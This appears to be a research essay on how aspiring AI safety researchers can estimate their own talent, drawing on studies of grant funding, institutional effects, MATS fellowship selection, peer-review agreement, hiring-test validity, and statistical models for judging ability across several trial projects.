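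The laureates' fathers rank at the 87th percentile on average, as they would if all the laureates came evenly from the richest 26% of families. That average fell from about the 92nd percentile in 1900 to the 85th today, equivalent to widening the range from the richest 16% of families to the richest 30%. When Novosad and colleagues ranked the fathers against the whole world instead of their own countries, the average rose to the 95th percentile and had barely changed since 1901. Olympiad contestants from poorer countries face a similar disadvantage. They go on to do less research than contestants from rich countries with equally high scores.

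Money may not be the main reason family background matters. Professors, doctors and scientists were at least 100 times as common among laureates' fathers as in the population, but business owners were only 2.5 times as common. This suggests knowing how science works helps children more than wealth does, though genes could also explain it. Novosad and colleagues doubt that genes explain most of the pattern, partly because Bell and colleagues found that primary-school test scores accounted for less than a third of the income gap in patenting. Genes can't plausibly explain the differences between countries, but nobody has measured how much they contribute within a country.

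### What an early grant changes

Comparing rich and poor families leaves room for differences in ability. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, came closer to isolating the effect of success itself. The Dutch research council awards early-career grants of €250,000 strictly in order of review scores. Applicants just above and just below the line had nearly identical scores, so which of them won was close to random. Their later careers differed considerably:

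| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much from later grants as those just below, a difference of about €180,000. This is the Matthew effect, in which early success brings further success regardless of merit.

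Part of the gap arose because losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Among those who did apply, about 44% of winners and 25% of losers got one. If losers had applied as often as winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, closing roughly a third of the gap. Winners who applied may have succeeded more often because the first grant impressed reviewers, or because the money gave them time to write better proposals.

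The Dutch gap may be unusually large. In pooled data from 14 programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of applicants just above the funding line later won further funding, compared with 18% just below, a difference that could be chance. The earlier winners applied again more often, but reviewers didn't clearly favour them. Gaps can also close over time. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that American biomedical researchers who narrowly missed a grant received $290,000 less than narrow winners from the National Institutes of Health over the next five years, but about the same amount in the five years after that.

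The early grants brought more money and better jobs, but no measurable improvement in research. Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) compared 814 finalists for British medical awards, adjusting for differences in their earlier records. Winners later raised more research money, but overall they published no more and were cited no more than the other finalists.

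Women who won the award received more citations than women who didn't, but there was no such gain among the men. In interviews, 14 of 24 female award holders had taken maternity leave during the award, and women stressed how much they valued its protected time. Women may really have benefited more, but the study was small and compared many outcomes.

These results count against the square-root model, which predicts that a large grant will noticeably raise output. Rejected applicants may have found other support, or publication counts may miss what the money improved. Still, a funder shouldn't assume that an extra grant will turn a near-miss into a much better researcher.

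### Mistaking advantages for ability

Where a person works may affect her output more than a single grant does. In *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, Chandra and Xu (2025) followed nearly 40,000 life scientists who changed institutions. They found that institutions accounted for 50% to 60% of the difference in output between places, so a scientist who moved to a place where colleagues published 20% more would publish about 10% to 12% more herself.

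The comparison wasn't randomised, and people may move when their work is already improving or declining. Output was measured by publications in leading journals, weighted by citations, and being at a famous institution might help researchers get published and cited. An earlier version, *Where Discovery Happens* (2025), found that more productive institutions tended to have more research money and large instruments, but didn't establish that these caused the difference. The presence of star researchers explained about two-thirds of the institutional effect.

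Suppose the average scientist at one institute produces twice as much as the average scientist at another. If 55% of this gap is due to the institutes, the same person would produce about 1.5 times as much at the stronger one. Someone there with 15 papers would have written about 10 at the weaker institute. So a scientist with 12 papers at the weaker institute is probably the more productive of the two, although her record looks worse. The scientist with 15 papers may overrate herself and would find out only by leaving, because Chandra and Xu found that people don't permanently keep an institution's advantages when they move.

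Prizes and jobs can make the error harder to notice. Someone who narrowly wins a grant may take it as proof of talent, a university may promote her because she won it, and the next funder may be impressed by the promotion. The last two judgements rest on the first, so the three are not independent. Meanwhile, an equally good applicant who narrowly lost may decide that she isn't good enough and stop applying. Bol and colleagues suggest telling such applicants how close they came. AI safety fellowships could do this with very little effort.

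Judges can also correct too much for resources. In the square-root example, the abler person produces 2 units of output per unit of resources and the other produces a third of a unit, so this measure makes her look six times as able when she is only twice as able. The jump at the Dutch funding line accounted for 40% of the later funding gap between the best and worst applicants, which leaves plenty of room for ability. Chandra and Xu also found that more productive people tended to work at more productive institutions, with a correlation of 0.3, so an impressive employer is weak evidence of ability.

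### Compute and access in AI safety

Safety researchers at the largest AI companies can answer questions that equally able outsiders can't. They have far more computing power, can study models before release, and can see internal data on how the models were trained and how they behave. Outsiders can examine models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are free to download, and they can test a company's released models by sending them questions. But to find out which stage of training made a company's newest model deceptive, they would need copies of the model saved at several stages, which companies rarely share.

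Outsiders may also have weaker tools. In METR's November 2026 pilot, people using a newer model worked 1.8 times as fast as people using an older one. If a company's staff have an unreleased model with a similar lead over the public ones, an outsider would have to be 1.8 times as fast as them with the same tools to keep up on that kind of task.

Outsiders can get some of this access. The British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested several companies' models before release in 2024 and 2025, so working for one of them can give a researcher early access to new models. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offers cloud computing and grants of up to £1 million. Companies run smaller schemes, such as OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which has offered up to $1,000 in credit for using the company's models. That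 is enough for a modest experiment but far too little to train a large model.

A fellowship can provide colleagues as well as money. If star researchers matter as much in AI safety as they seem to in the life sciences, a newcomer may gain more from a good mentor than from the stipend.

AI research agents, which can write code and run experiments with little supervision, have made money more useful. A laboratory that wanted ten more assistants used to have to recruit, train and manage them. It can now start ten more agents in minutes, so its returns to extra money should diminish more slowly, which means a larger exponent in the model. If the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a person needs 2.4 times the resources, instead of four times, to match someone twice as able.

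Cheaper agents help people with little money too, but they don't necessarily help them catch up. If the price of research labour falls to a tenth, everyone's resources buy ten times as much. In the square-root model, the abler person's output then rises from 2 to 6.3 and the richer person's from 3 to 9.5, so the ratio stays the same. The abler person does gain on the richer person if she can now afford a project that used to need a team.

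Money helps less once checking results becomes the bottleneck. Someone who can properly judge 20 results a week gains little from paying for agents that produce 200, unless other agents can be trusted to check them.

### Independence from employers

Taking a job for the access can reduce a researcher's freedom. Her employer has a reason to doubt any flaw she finds that would delay a product, and she has a reason not to look very hard for one. An outsider can publish the same finding more freely but is less likely to have the access needed to make it.

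In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Wei Dai suggests that overconfidence and institutional incentives may sometimes delay important ideas by years or decades, and that even much cleverer people can't always make up for this. He credits part of his success to having enough money to avoid institutional pressures. The money also let him study questions that are hard to justify to a funder, and change direction quickly. He thinks the advantages of ability, self-doubt and independence multiply, so independence would be most valuable to someone who is already capable and in the habit of doubting their own ideas.

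He also thinks most people would have to sacrifice too much for independence. He advises them to watch for chances to get rich quickly, but his own later gains came partly from two to three years of full-time trading, when he put his intellectual interests almost completely aside. People with families can rarely take such risks.

Grants only partly replace private wealth, because a researcher who lives on them needs the approval of a small group of grantmakers. A researcher who relies on a company's access scheme may hesitate to criticise that company. Researchers can reduce this dependence by having several funders or by doing work that needs no special access.

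### Options for someone without power

Someone without money or position can try to gain them. Suppose a job comes with 9 units of resources. A person with an ability of 2 produces 2 alone and would produce 6 in the job. If the runner-up has an ability of 1 and would produce 3, she adds 3 by taking the job, more than she would add outside it. But if the runner-up's ability is 1.5, she adds only 1.5 and should stay where she is, assuming the runner-up shares her aims and has nothing else useful to do. If the runner-up cares little about safety, the case for taking the job is much stronger.

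Gaining power also takes time. If Jack Clark is right that AI research may well need no human involvement by the end of 2028, a person starting now has about two years to gain influence and use it. In that case, a job that gives her access immediately is worth more than slowly working up to a senior post. Given the Dutch results, she has reason to apply again after a narrow rejection, but not to expect that winning will improve her research.

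She could instead advise people who already have power. In the model, someone with an ability of 1 and 900 units of resources produces 30. Advice that makes this person 10% more effective adds 3, more than the adviser could produce alone. But the powerful person has to listen and to want a similar outcome, and bad advice does harm on the same scale. Advisers also get poor feedback and can easily overrate their influence, because an official who follows a recommendation may have planned to do so anyway. Advising suits someone who knows a subject that officials or executives need to understand soon, and who can already reach them.

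Her remaining option is to choose work in which resources matter little. A rival of equal ability with 100 times the resources produces ten times as much if the exponent is 0.5, but only 2.5 times as much if it is 0.2. Finding flaws in published safety arguments, stating vague problems precisely and studying small open models all need little money. Such work also leaves her free to criticise companies, though they may ignore her.

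AI may reduce the range of research that people can do with little money. Mathematics used to need little more than time and a library, but the mathematician who proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Claude worked at Anthropic, the company that makes it. A newcomer who chooses theory because it is inexpensive has reason to check whether a well-funded group could soon do the same work with agents. Questions that nobody has yet stated clearly enough to give to agents are a safer choice.

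## How well funders, employers and peers pick out talent

A researcher who is unsure how promising she is can apply for grants, fellowships and jobs and let others judge. A grantmaker who has read 500 applications knows the competition much better than any one applicant does. Lewis's argument for modesty implies that the applicant should mostly accept the grantmaker's verdict, as long as the grantmaker is more accurate than she is.

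### How AI safety funders decide

The Long-Term Future Fund gave many people in the field their first grant. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in 2026. In the fund's *April 2019* (2019), its managers describe making decisions through a mix of independent votes and discussion. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, each manager tried to judge by their own subjective worldview whether a grant was a good enough use of limited money.

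The Long-Term Future Fund's bar for grants also rose. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*), but 19.3% over the following eleven months (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). Average monthly payments fell by about a third between the two periods. The applications may have become weaker too, but some people whom the fund rejected in 2023 would probably have received a grant a year earlier. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund's managers say that more donations would let them pay for projects similar to, or slightly worse than, the ones they had narrowly turned down.

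Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers made grants part-time alongside other work. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* defends this choice on the grounds that grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply without many years of prior experience in it. People who do the work may be better judges, but they also know many of the applicants. A commenter on the announcement expected much of the remaining money to go to the grantmakers' friends and former colleagues.

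Other funders divide the judgement differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund developed the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects and each donor chooses which evaluators to trust, and how much. If eight evaluators dislike a project and two love it, a donor who trusts those two can still fund it. Regranting schemes such as Manifund's go further by giving individuals their own budgets, so one person can back a researcher whom a committee would reject. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder in the field, organised its 2025 call for technical proposals around 21 research areas. It offered about $40 million and asked for a 300-word expression of interest first. An applicant's chances depended partly on how well her idea fitted those areas.

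Funders have published little evidence on how well they choose. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) used mostly public information to look up what had become of the fund's early grantees. His review can't show whether the fund chose well, because he did not look at the people it had turned down.

It's also hard to judge a funder by its successes when it expects very few. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, and the occasional great success to make up for the rest. Suppose 2% of one funder's grants become great successes, and 1% of another's. After 100 grants each, there is about a 40% chance that the worse funder has had at least as many successes as the better one. After 820 grants each, the chance is about 6%.

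### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS has checked its own selection far more thoroughly. It describes the process as a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows, so that its staff don't need to be experts in every branch of the field. It tells applicants that it accepts about 4% to 7% of them, and that the strongest show commitment to the mission, have relevant research or skills, and provide credible references.

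For the round that begins in January 2027, applicants answered questions about their background, named two referees and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants in experimental research who advanced then took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors then rank the applicants they want, often after interviews and work tests, and a matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' preferences.

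MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* examines the central score that decided which applicants mentors saw in summer 2026. In experimental research, a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor had ranked outscored a randomly chosen unranked applicant 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is that high partly because low scores kept some applicants from ever reaching a mentor. Among those who did reach one, it was 68%.

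Predicting whom mentors will choose is easier than predicting who will do good research. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers a coding test that MATS used in three earlier rounds. The test predicted admission between 70% and 78% of the time, but its correlations with mentors' later ratings of the fellows were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

Using everything in the application helped somewhat. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the combined features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three rounds. These figures are too high, because a formula fitted to about 60 people will fit some of the variation by chance. MATS seems to have used five features in the first of those rounds. Five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people, so the 8% is no better than chance. With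 nine features, the usual correction lowers the other two figures to about 24% and 12%.

The ratings are also an imperfect measure of how well fellows did. Mentors scored four qualities separately, but according to MATS (2026), a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation. Other reviewers graded the research plans fellows wrote during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, and hardly at all with later publications. Because two groups of experts who have seen the fellows' work disagree this much, nobody could predict both sets of scores well from an application.

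Mentors also want different things. In summer 2026, mentors working on interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills, while those working on keeping AI systems under control favoured software engineering and soft skills. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the central score with the order in which 25 mentors or teams ranked their chosen applicants. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88 and averaged about 0.15. Many of the extreme values are probably due to chance, because some teams ranked only five people. Two random orderings of five people have a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative, about a third of the time.

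Even a very successful applicant can be rejected many times. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who interviewed with twelve mentors, an unusually large number for that round, and was accepted by five of them.

### Why the people turned away matter

MATS can compare fellows only with other fellows, which hides much of what its selection achieves. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5.7% by that score. The people admitted have similar scores, so among them the correlation falls to about 0.21, an effect called range restriction. With 60 fellows, the margin of error is about 0.25, so a useful score could easily look worthless. Range restriction may explain why MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between the central score and a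 five-hour engineering test designed outside MATS. All 87 people who completed the test had already passed several filters.

Selecting on several qualities at once makes the problem worse. If a programme admits anyone whose coding and research scores add up to at least 15, someone admitted with 6 for coding must have at least 9 for research, while someone with 9 for coding may have only 6. Among those admitted, better coders will tend to be weaker researchers, so coding can seem useless or even harmful although it helped the programme choose. MATS recommends dropping or playing down its coding test because three rounds gave the same result. But all three rounds had this problem, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

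Looking only at the people admitted can also make selection seem better than it is. If 80% of fellows do good research, the programme may have chosen very well, or 75% of the people it rejected might also have done good research with the same mentors and money. MATS surveys its alumni, but we can't tell from their answers which is true.

MATS has a little evidence about applicants its filter would normally exclude. In summer 2026, it sent mentors 118 extra applicants with low central scores, and mentors ranked 11% of them, compared with 24% of everyone who reached that stage. MATS excluded 1,187 people based on the score that summer. If mentors would have ranked even 5% of them, they missed about 59 people they would have wanted, compared with the 189 they ranked.

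Another 14 people failed the central stage but had trained with Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mentors ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's process. Nanda explains in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that he asks applicants for so much work because he wants the best people, "not just those who look good on paper". These results suggest that longer trial work can reveal ability that an application form misses. But Nanda was largely judging people he had helped to train, so he may have been generous or may have taught them well.

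### How far reviewers agree

In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran that year's NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested its reviewers by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 26% of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23%, and about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the process had been rerun. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about 37.5%. Reviewers therefore agree much more often than they would by chance, mainly because they reject many of the same papers.

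Agreement between reviewers would matter less if their scores predicted a paper's influence. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) found no correlation between scores and later citations among the accepted 2014 papers, but did find one among the rejected papers. At ICML 2023, scores predicted citations better among accepted papers than among rejected ones. These results conflict, so it would be unwise to read much into small score differences in either group.

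Grant reviewers have a similar record. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers score 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than their scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were trying to distinguish between good proposals.

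Reviewers' scores have some predictive value over a wider range of applications. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after adjusting for the applicants' earlier records. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the projects scoring in the top fifth and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group. A funder can reasonably trust its reviewers to remove weak applications, but has much less reason to trust them to choose the best 20 from the best 40.

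### Interviews and work tests

Employers have more evidence about their methods than funders do, but they have also had to revise it downwards. For decades, psychologists enlarged the correlations between hiring tests and job performance to correct for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, showed that they had often corrected too much. Many studies had tested existing employees whom nobody had hired on the strength of that test, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' would. The new estimates are lower than the figures that psychologists had relied on since 1998:

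| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

These figures replace the correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 that 80,000 Hours took from a 2016 review. Even a structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a fixed scheme, explains only about 18% of the variation in performance, and an informal chat explains about 4%.

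People's ratings of their own ability correlate with their performance at about 0.29, so a good interview predicts performance better than self-assessment does, but an informal one probably doesn't. The comparison is rough because the hiring figures include a correction for errors in measuring performance and the self-rating figure doesn't. Most of the jobs in these studies also give clearer feedback than conceptual alignment research does, so AI safety employers may be worse at picking out talent than the table suggests.

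### Judges, neighbours and friends

Choosing founders is more like choosing independent researchers, because both work without a boss and a few may succeed enormously. McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard*, studied a Nigerian business-plan competition that gave large grants to its winners. They followed entrants for three years, including many who had not won. AI safety funders have failed to do this. The judges' scores were unrelated to the businesses' survival, sales, profits or number of employees. Simple models based on a few facts about the entrants, such as age, ability and line of business, had a little predictive power. Machine-learning methods did no better, and every method predicted poorly.

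In India, people who knew the entrepreneurs did better at picking out talent. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked small-business owners in a city in Maharashtra to rank their neighbours by how much they would gain from extra money, then gave grants of about $100 to randomly selected owners. The grants earned an average of 9.4% a month, but an estimated 24% to 30% for owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third.

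When the neighbours believed that their rankings would influence who got a grant, they favoured their families and friends. Paying them for accurate answers restored much of their honesty.

In AI safety, the closest equivalent to a neighbour is a former supervisor or collaborator. MATS found that references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than other kinds of reference. They were also modestly linked to mentors' later ratings, although other parts of the application mostly accounted for this. A referee who wants to help a student has the same motive to exaggerate as the neighbours had. A funder could ask the referee to rank the last five people she supervised, as authors can rank their papers, and could keep a record of how her earlier favourites turned out.

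Friends and colleagues can also help someone who isn't applying for anything. *Who knows what about a person?* (Vazire, 2010) compared 165 people's ratings of themselves with ratings by their friends and by strangers, and checked all of them against tests and behaviour in a laboratory. People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends did, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. For talkativeness and similar traits, all three groups were about equally accurate.

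Vazire's explanation is that others can't see a person's anxiety, while vanity distorts how people judge themselves on qualities they badly want to have. A researcher could therefore trust her own judgment of whether she could bear two years of uncertain work alone, and ask colleagues whether her ideas are original. But the participants were students and their friends, and a friend who admires her ideas may know nothing about alignment.

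### What a rejection says about the applicant

When places are scarce, a programme will reject most of the best applicants unless it selects very accurately. Suppose MATS's decisions in summer 2026 had a correlation of 0.5 with applicants' true potential, which is higher than for any method in the hiring table. With 126 offers for 2,203 applicants, MATS would still have rejected about 94 of the 126 most promising people.

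Before the decision, an average applicant had a 5.7% chance of being among the 126 most promising. That chance falls to about 4.5% after a rejection and rises to about 25% after an offer, so an offer is much stronger evidence than a rejection. Someone who had good independent reasons to put her chance at 50% should lower it only to about 44% after a rejection.

An applicant can learn more from the stage at which she was rejected than from the rejection itself. About 90% of applicants passed the first screen. If that screen was equally accurate, someone who failed it has only about a 0.3% chance of being among the 126 most promising, so she should take the result seriously unless she filled in the form carelessly. Someone whom several mentors interviewed has learned that she was competitive. Between those two stages, an AI model graded the applications, and MATS found signs that its process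 was penalising applicants for writing that looked AI-generated, something they could easily change.

Several rejections are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than people tend to think. If five programmes chose independently and each was as accurate as in the example, five rejections would lower a 50% chance to about 22%. But real programmes look at the same CV, references and publications, so one gap in an applicant's record can lead to all five rejections.

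Applying again after a rejection is reasonable. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Among applicants in experimental research who reached the mentors, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. Some returning applicants had probably improved or learned how to write a better application. Others had come close the first time, while weaker applicants gave up, so someone screened out early shouldn't expect her chances to double. MATS says earlier applications don't count against anyone, and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

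A rejection is better evidence about an applicant's next step than about her talent. The programme won't pay for her work this year, which may be decisive if she has no savings. The rejection is weaker evidence about whether she should look for another funder or a different role.

### Following up the people who were rejected

MATS could test its judgement at little cost, because it already has scores for everyone who applied. In summer 2026, 678 applicants reached the mentors but received no offer. Three years later, MATS could pay each of them to submit their best piece of work, and ask experts to grade it alongside the fellows' work without knowing who wrote what. If rejected applicants with high scores had done no better than those with low scores, the scores would have been a poor measure of ability. MATS would also need to trace people who left the field, since wrong decisions may have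 harmed discouraged applicants most.

Fellows might still do better only because of the help they received. A lottery could separate the effect of that help from the effect of good selection. In each round, MATS could fill 20 of its roughly 120 places at random from applicants who met a minimum standard but whom mentors hadn't chosen, and not tell the graders which fellows came in that way.

Comparing fellows chosen by lottery with those chosen by mentors would show what selection adds, since both groups would have had the same training. Comparing the lottery fellows with people who lost the draw would show what the training adds. About 55 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 25%, so the lottery would have to run for three rounds. If mentors choose well, some strong applicants would lose places to weaker ones during those rounds.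 If the lottery fellows did as well as the mentors' choices, funders should spend less on choosing and more on creating places, and applicants would have good reason to stop treating a rejection as a judgment of their ability.

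## Testing a claim of talent over time

Someone who trusts neither her own opinion of her talent nor a selection committee's can do some of the work and see how good the results are. Trial work takes longer than an application, but it is more like the job, and she can repeat it.

### The case for trying first

In 2022 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the largest share of young people in that community should try technical AI safety research for a few months. He reasoned that people can't tell whether they would be very good at a kind of work until they try it, so they should start with the work in which being very good would achieve the most. He ranked technical safety research first, and thought people should move to the next option only when they have good evidence that they are unsuited to the current one.

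He thought people gave up on it too easily. Some compared themselves with fluent researchers and decided they weren't clever enough, when a couple of weeks of focused study might have taught them the same concepts and vocabulary.

In May 2023, about a year after ranking the options, he withdrew his conclusion. He had come to see policy work as more tractable and alignment research as less so, and he now thought that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance. He made exceptions for those with outstanding research talent or a very strong fit for something else, and he still stood by much of his reasoning. Someone who had followed the original advice by reading for three months lost little, but someone who had enrolled in a doctorate stood to lose more.

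A grantmaker writing on the same forum suggested testing general aptitudes, such as managing people, programming or explaining ideas to a particular audience. A person can find out almost anywhere whether she manages people well, whereas it is partly luck whether a given organisation has a vacancy. For independent research on big conceptual questions, he listed some signs of progress: the person keeps producing work without supervision, several people whose judgment she respects think she has made new and valid points, and she meets people who could help her get funding or a job. He guessed that someone extremely well suited to this research would mostly reach that point in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week.

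Missing these milestones counts less against a beginner if many good researchers are slow to reach them. Suppose one beginner in ten is an excellent fit, and 10% of the others reach the milestones within a year. If 80% of the excellent ones also do, a beginner who fails has only about a 2% chance of being one of them. If only 40% do, her chance is still 7%, not far below the 10% she started with.

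### Objections to judging people early

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a November 2022 post by a student about to leave Stanford for alignment work, argues that after a year nobody can be confident how good a researcher someone will become. It objects to advice that sorts people by a fixed level of ability, because people can improve in ways they haven't yet tried.

Commenters gave some support for the idea that good researchers start slowly. One had heard from researchers that six months of work is hard to evaluate and that one to two years is more realistic. The same commenter reported that John Wentworth, who has tried to train alignment researchers, thinks people have about five years' worth of bad ideas to get through before they reach good ones. If he is right, a one-year trial would end while people are still working through their bad ideas. But this is second-hand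 opinion, and nobody in the discussion had counted how many successful researchers started slowly.

Early judgments of talent can also be wrong. At a workshop in 2015, a senior member of the community said that another commenter was probably not smart enough for alignment. The commenter had by then studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Two years later, the senior member admitted the mistake. The commenter had stayed only because other senior people were encouraging, and said they had not yet done much impressive alignment research.

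The student suspected that constant hints about not being good enough were a major cause of burnout, but didn't know whether burnout was more common in this community than elsewhere. One person who replied described the opposite harm. He had tried AI safety, failed, and wished somebody had told him more bluntly to stop. He was happier in a relaxed, well-paid machine-learning job. A person can reduce both harms by deciding in advance when she will judge her progress, so that she neither judges it every day nor puts it off indefinitely.

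A commenter also objected that bad alignment work can easily do more harm than good, and compared the field with medicine, which filters students repeatedly because bad doctors are dangerous. The strength of this objection depends on what the beginner does. She harms hardly anybody by reproducing an experiment or showing a draft to critics, but she could do real damage by advising a government badly. The field can let almost anyone try low-risk work and be strict about who does high-risk work.

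### How much several projects reveal

Suppose that research ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score on any one project is the person's ability plus luck, which has a standard deviation of 1.5. After *n* projects, the best estimate of her ability is:

estimate = average score × *n* / (*n* + 2.25)

The 2.25 is the variance of the luck, 1.5 squared. The table follows a researcher whose scores average +2.5:

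| Projects | Best estimate of ability | Chance of being in the top 1% | Chance of being in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 3% | 27% |
| 4 | +1.6 | 11% | 70% |
| 9 | +2.0 | 23% | 95% |

The top 1% begins at about +2.3. Her average is above that from the start, but because of regression to the mean, her ability is probably below it. She would need about 30 projects at this average, or ten years at four months each, to have an even chance of being in the top 1%. In the time most people can spend on a trial, she can find out whether she is in the top tenth, but not whether she is in the top 1%.

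This model doesn't assume an extreme amount of luck. Its scores for two projects by the same person have a correlation of 0.31. Mentors and other reviewers agreed even less when they graded MATS fellows, though the two groups were judging different things.

Averaging removes luck only if the luck is independent from one project to the next. Suppose half of the variance in luck comes from the taste of a single judge who grades everything. After nine projects, the best estimate is +1.1 instead of +2.0, and more projects with the same average can't raise it above +1.2. If three judges with independent tastes grade all nine projects, the estimate is +1.7. A beginner whose only judge is a mentor would therefore learn more by finding a second judge than by doing a tenth project for the same mentor.

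The formula also assumes that ability stays the same, which the Stanford student denied. Someone whose four projects score −1, 0, +1 and +2 may be improving quickly, and her average of +0.5 would then understate what she can do now. If her ability never changed, though, luck alone would still produce a rise at least that steep about 7% of the time. The trend is therefore a good reason to do a fifth project, but not a good reason to resign from a job.

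### Carrying on after advice to stop

People who have put effort into an idea are often reluctant to drop it. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) surveyed independent inventors whom experts had advised to stop. The advice was highly informative about an invention's prospects, but 29% still spent money on the invention afterwards and 51% still spent time on it. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and people who had spent more before the advice also spent more after it. Overconfidence in their own judgment made no difference.

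In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza found that the longer inventors had worked on their inventions, the more heavily they discounted expert advice to stop. If researchers behave similarly, they would do best to decide before they start what would make them stop.

But persistence isn't always a mistake. Åstebro's *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003) followed 1,091 inventions, including some whose inventors had not been told to stop. Only 75 reached the market, and 60% of those lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%. Rare successes like these raised the average return across all the inventions to 11.4%, which is respectable but lower than the long-run return on early-stage venture capital. The study doesn't show how the inventors who ignored advice to stop did as a group, so it can't establish that they should have followed it.

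### Planning a trial before it starts

A researcher can guard against optimism by writing down what she expects before each project. She might put a 60% chance on finishing within three months, and a 30% chance on both of her judges saying they would fund a follow-up. Then she can't later persuade herself that a weak result is what she had hoped for. She should also count every project. In the model, a researcher of average ability who completes nine projects can expect her best one to score about +2.2, so a portfolio of her best work is poor evidence of ability unless a funder knows how many projects she left out.

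A researcher should choose the judges of her work before she has results, because afterwards she may be tempted to choose people who are likely to be kind. The judges should know the area and have no stake in her career, and at least one of them should doubt her approach. If possible, they should grade her work alongside other people's, without knowing whose is whose, so that she learns how it compares as well as whether they liked it.

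The stopping rule should also allow for luck. Suppose she plans to stop if her average falls below +1. After one project, 16% of researchers with a true ability of +2.5 would wrongly stop, and 25% of average researchers would continue. After four projects, those figures fall to 2% and 9%. If she has to make a decision after the first project, a lower bar is better. With a bar of 0, only about 5% of the +2.5 researchers would stop, though half of the average ones would continue.

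This favours starting with a small commitment and a low bar, and raising both as evidence accumulates. An appendix to the 2022 forum post proposes a sequence that starts with six hours on the open problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows. People who find those hours among the worst of their week may not be suited to the work. Those who enjoy them spend between 20 and 150 hours on the basics, then at least eight hours summarising research for a wider audience and eight more studying what leading researchers are trying to do. They start original research and apply for funding only after completing these steps.

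The appendix, whose author calls himself highly non-expert, relies on enjoyment at the first step. Enjoyment matters because people who dislike research rarely do it for years, but it is weak evidence of how capable someone is relative to others. A beginner could add a graded task at each later stage, and give up her salary only after several good results from different judges.

She doesn't have to make it a career. One independent researcher took up alignment as a hobby in 2019, hoping at most to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad. He blogged about different ones in his free time for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected him, but another funder saw the application and made him an offer a few months later. He had a full-time job and children and found the hobby exhausting, but he didn't lose his income when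 his first ideas failed.

### Who pays for a newcomer's first trial

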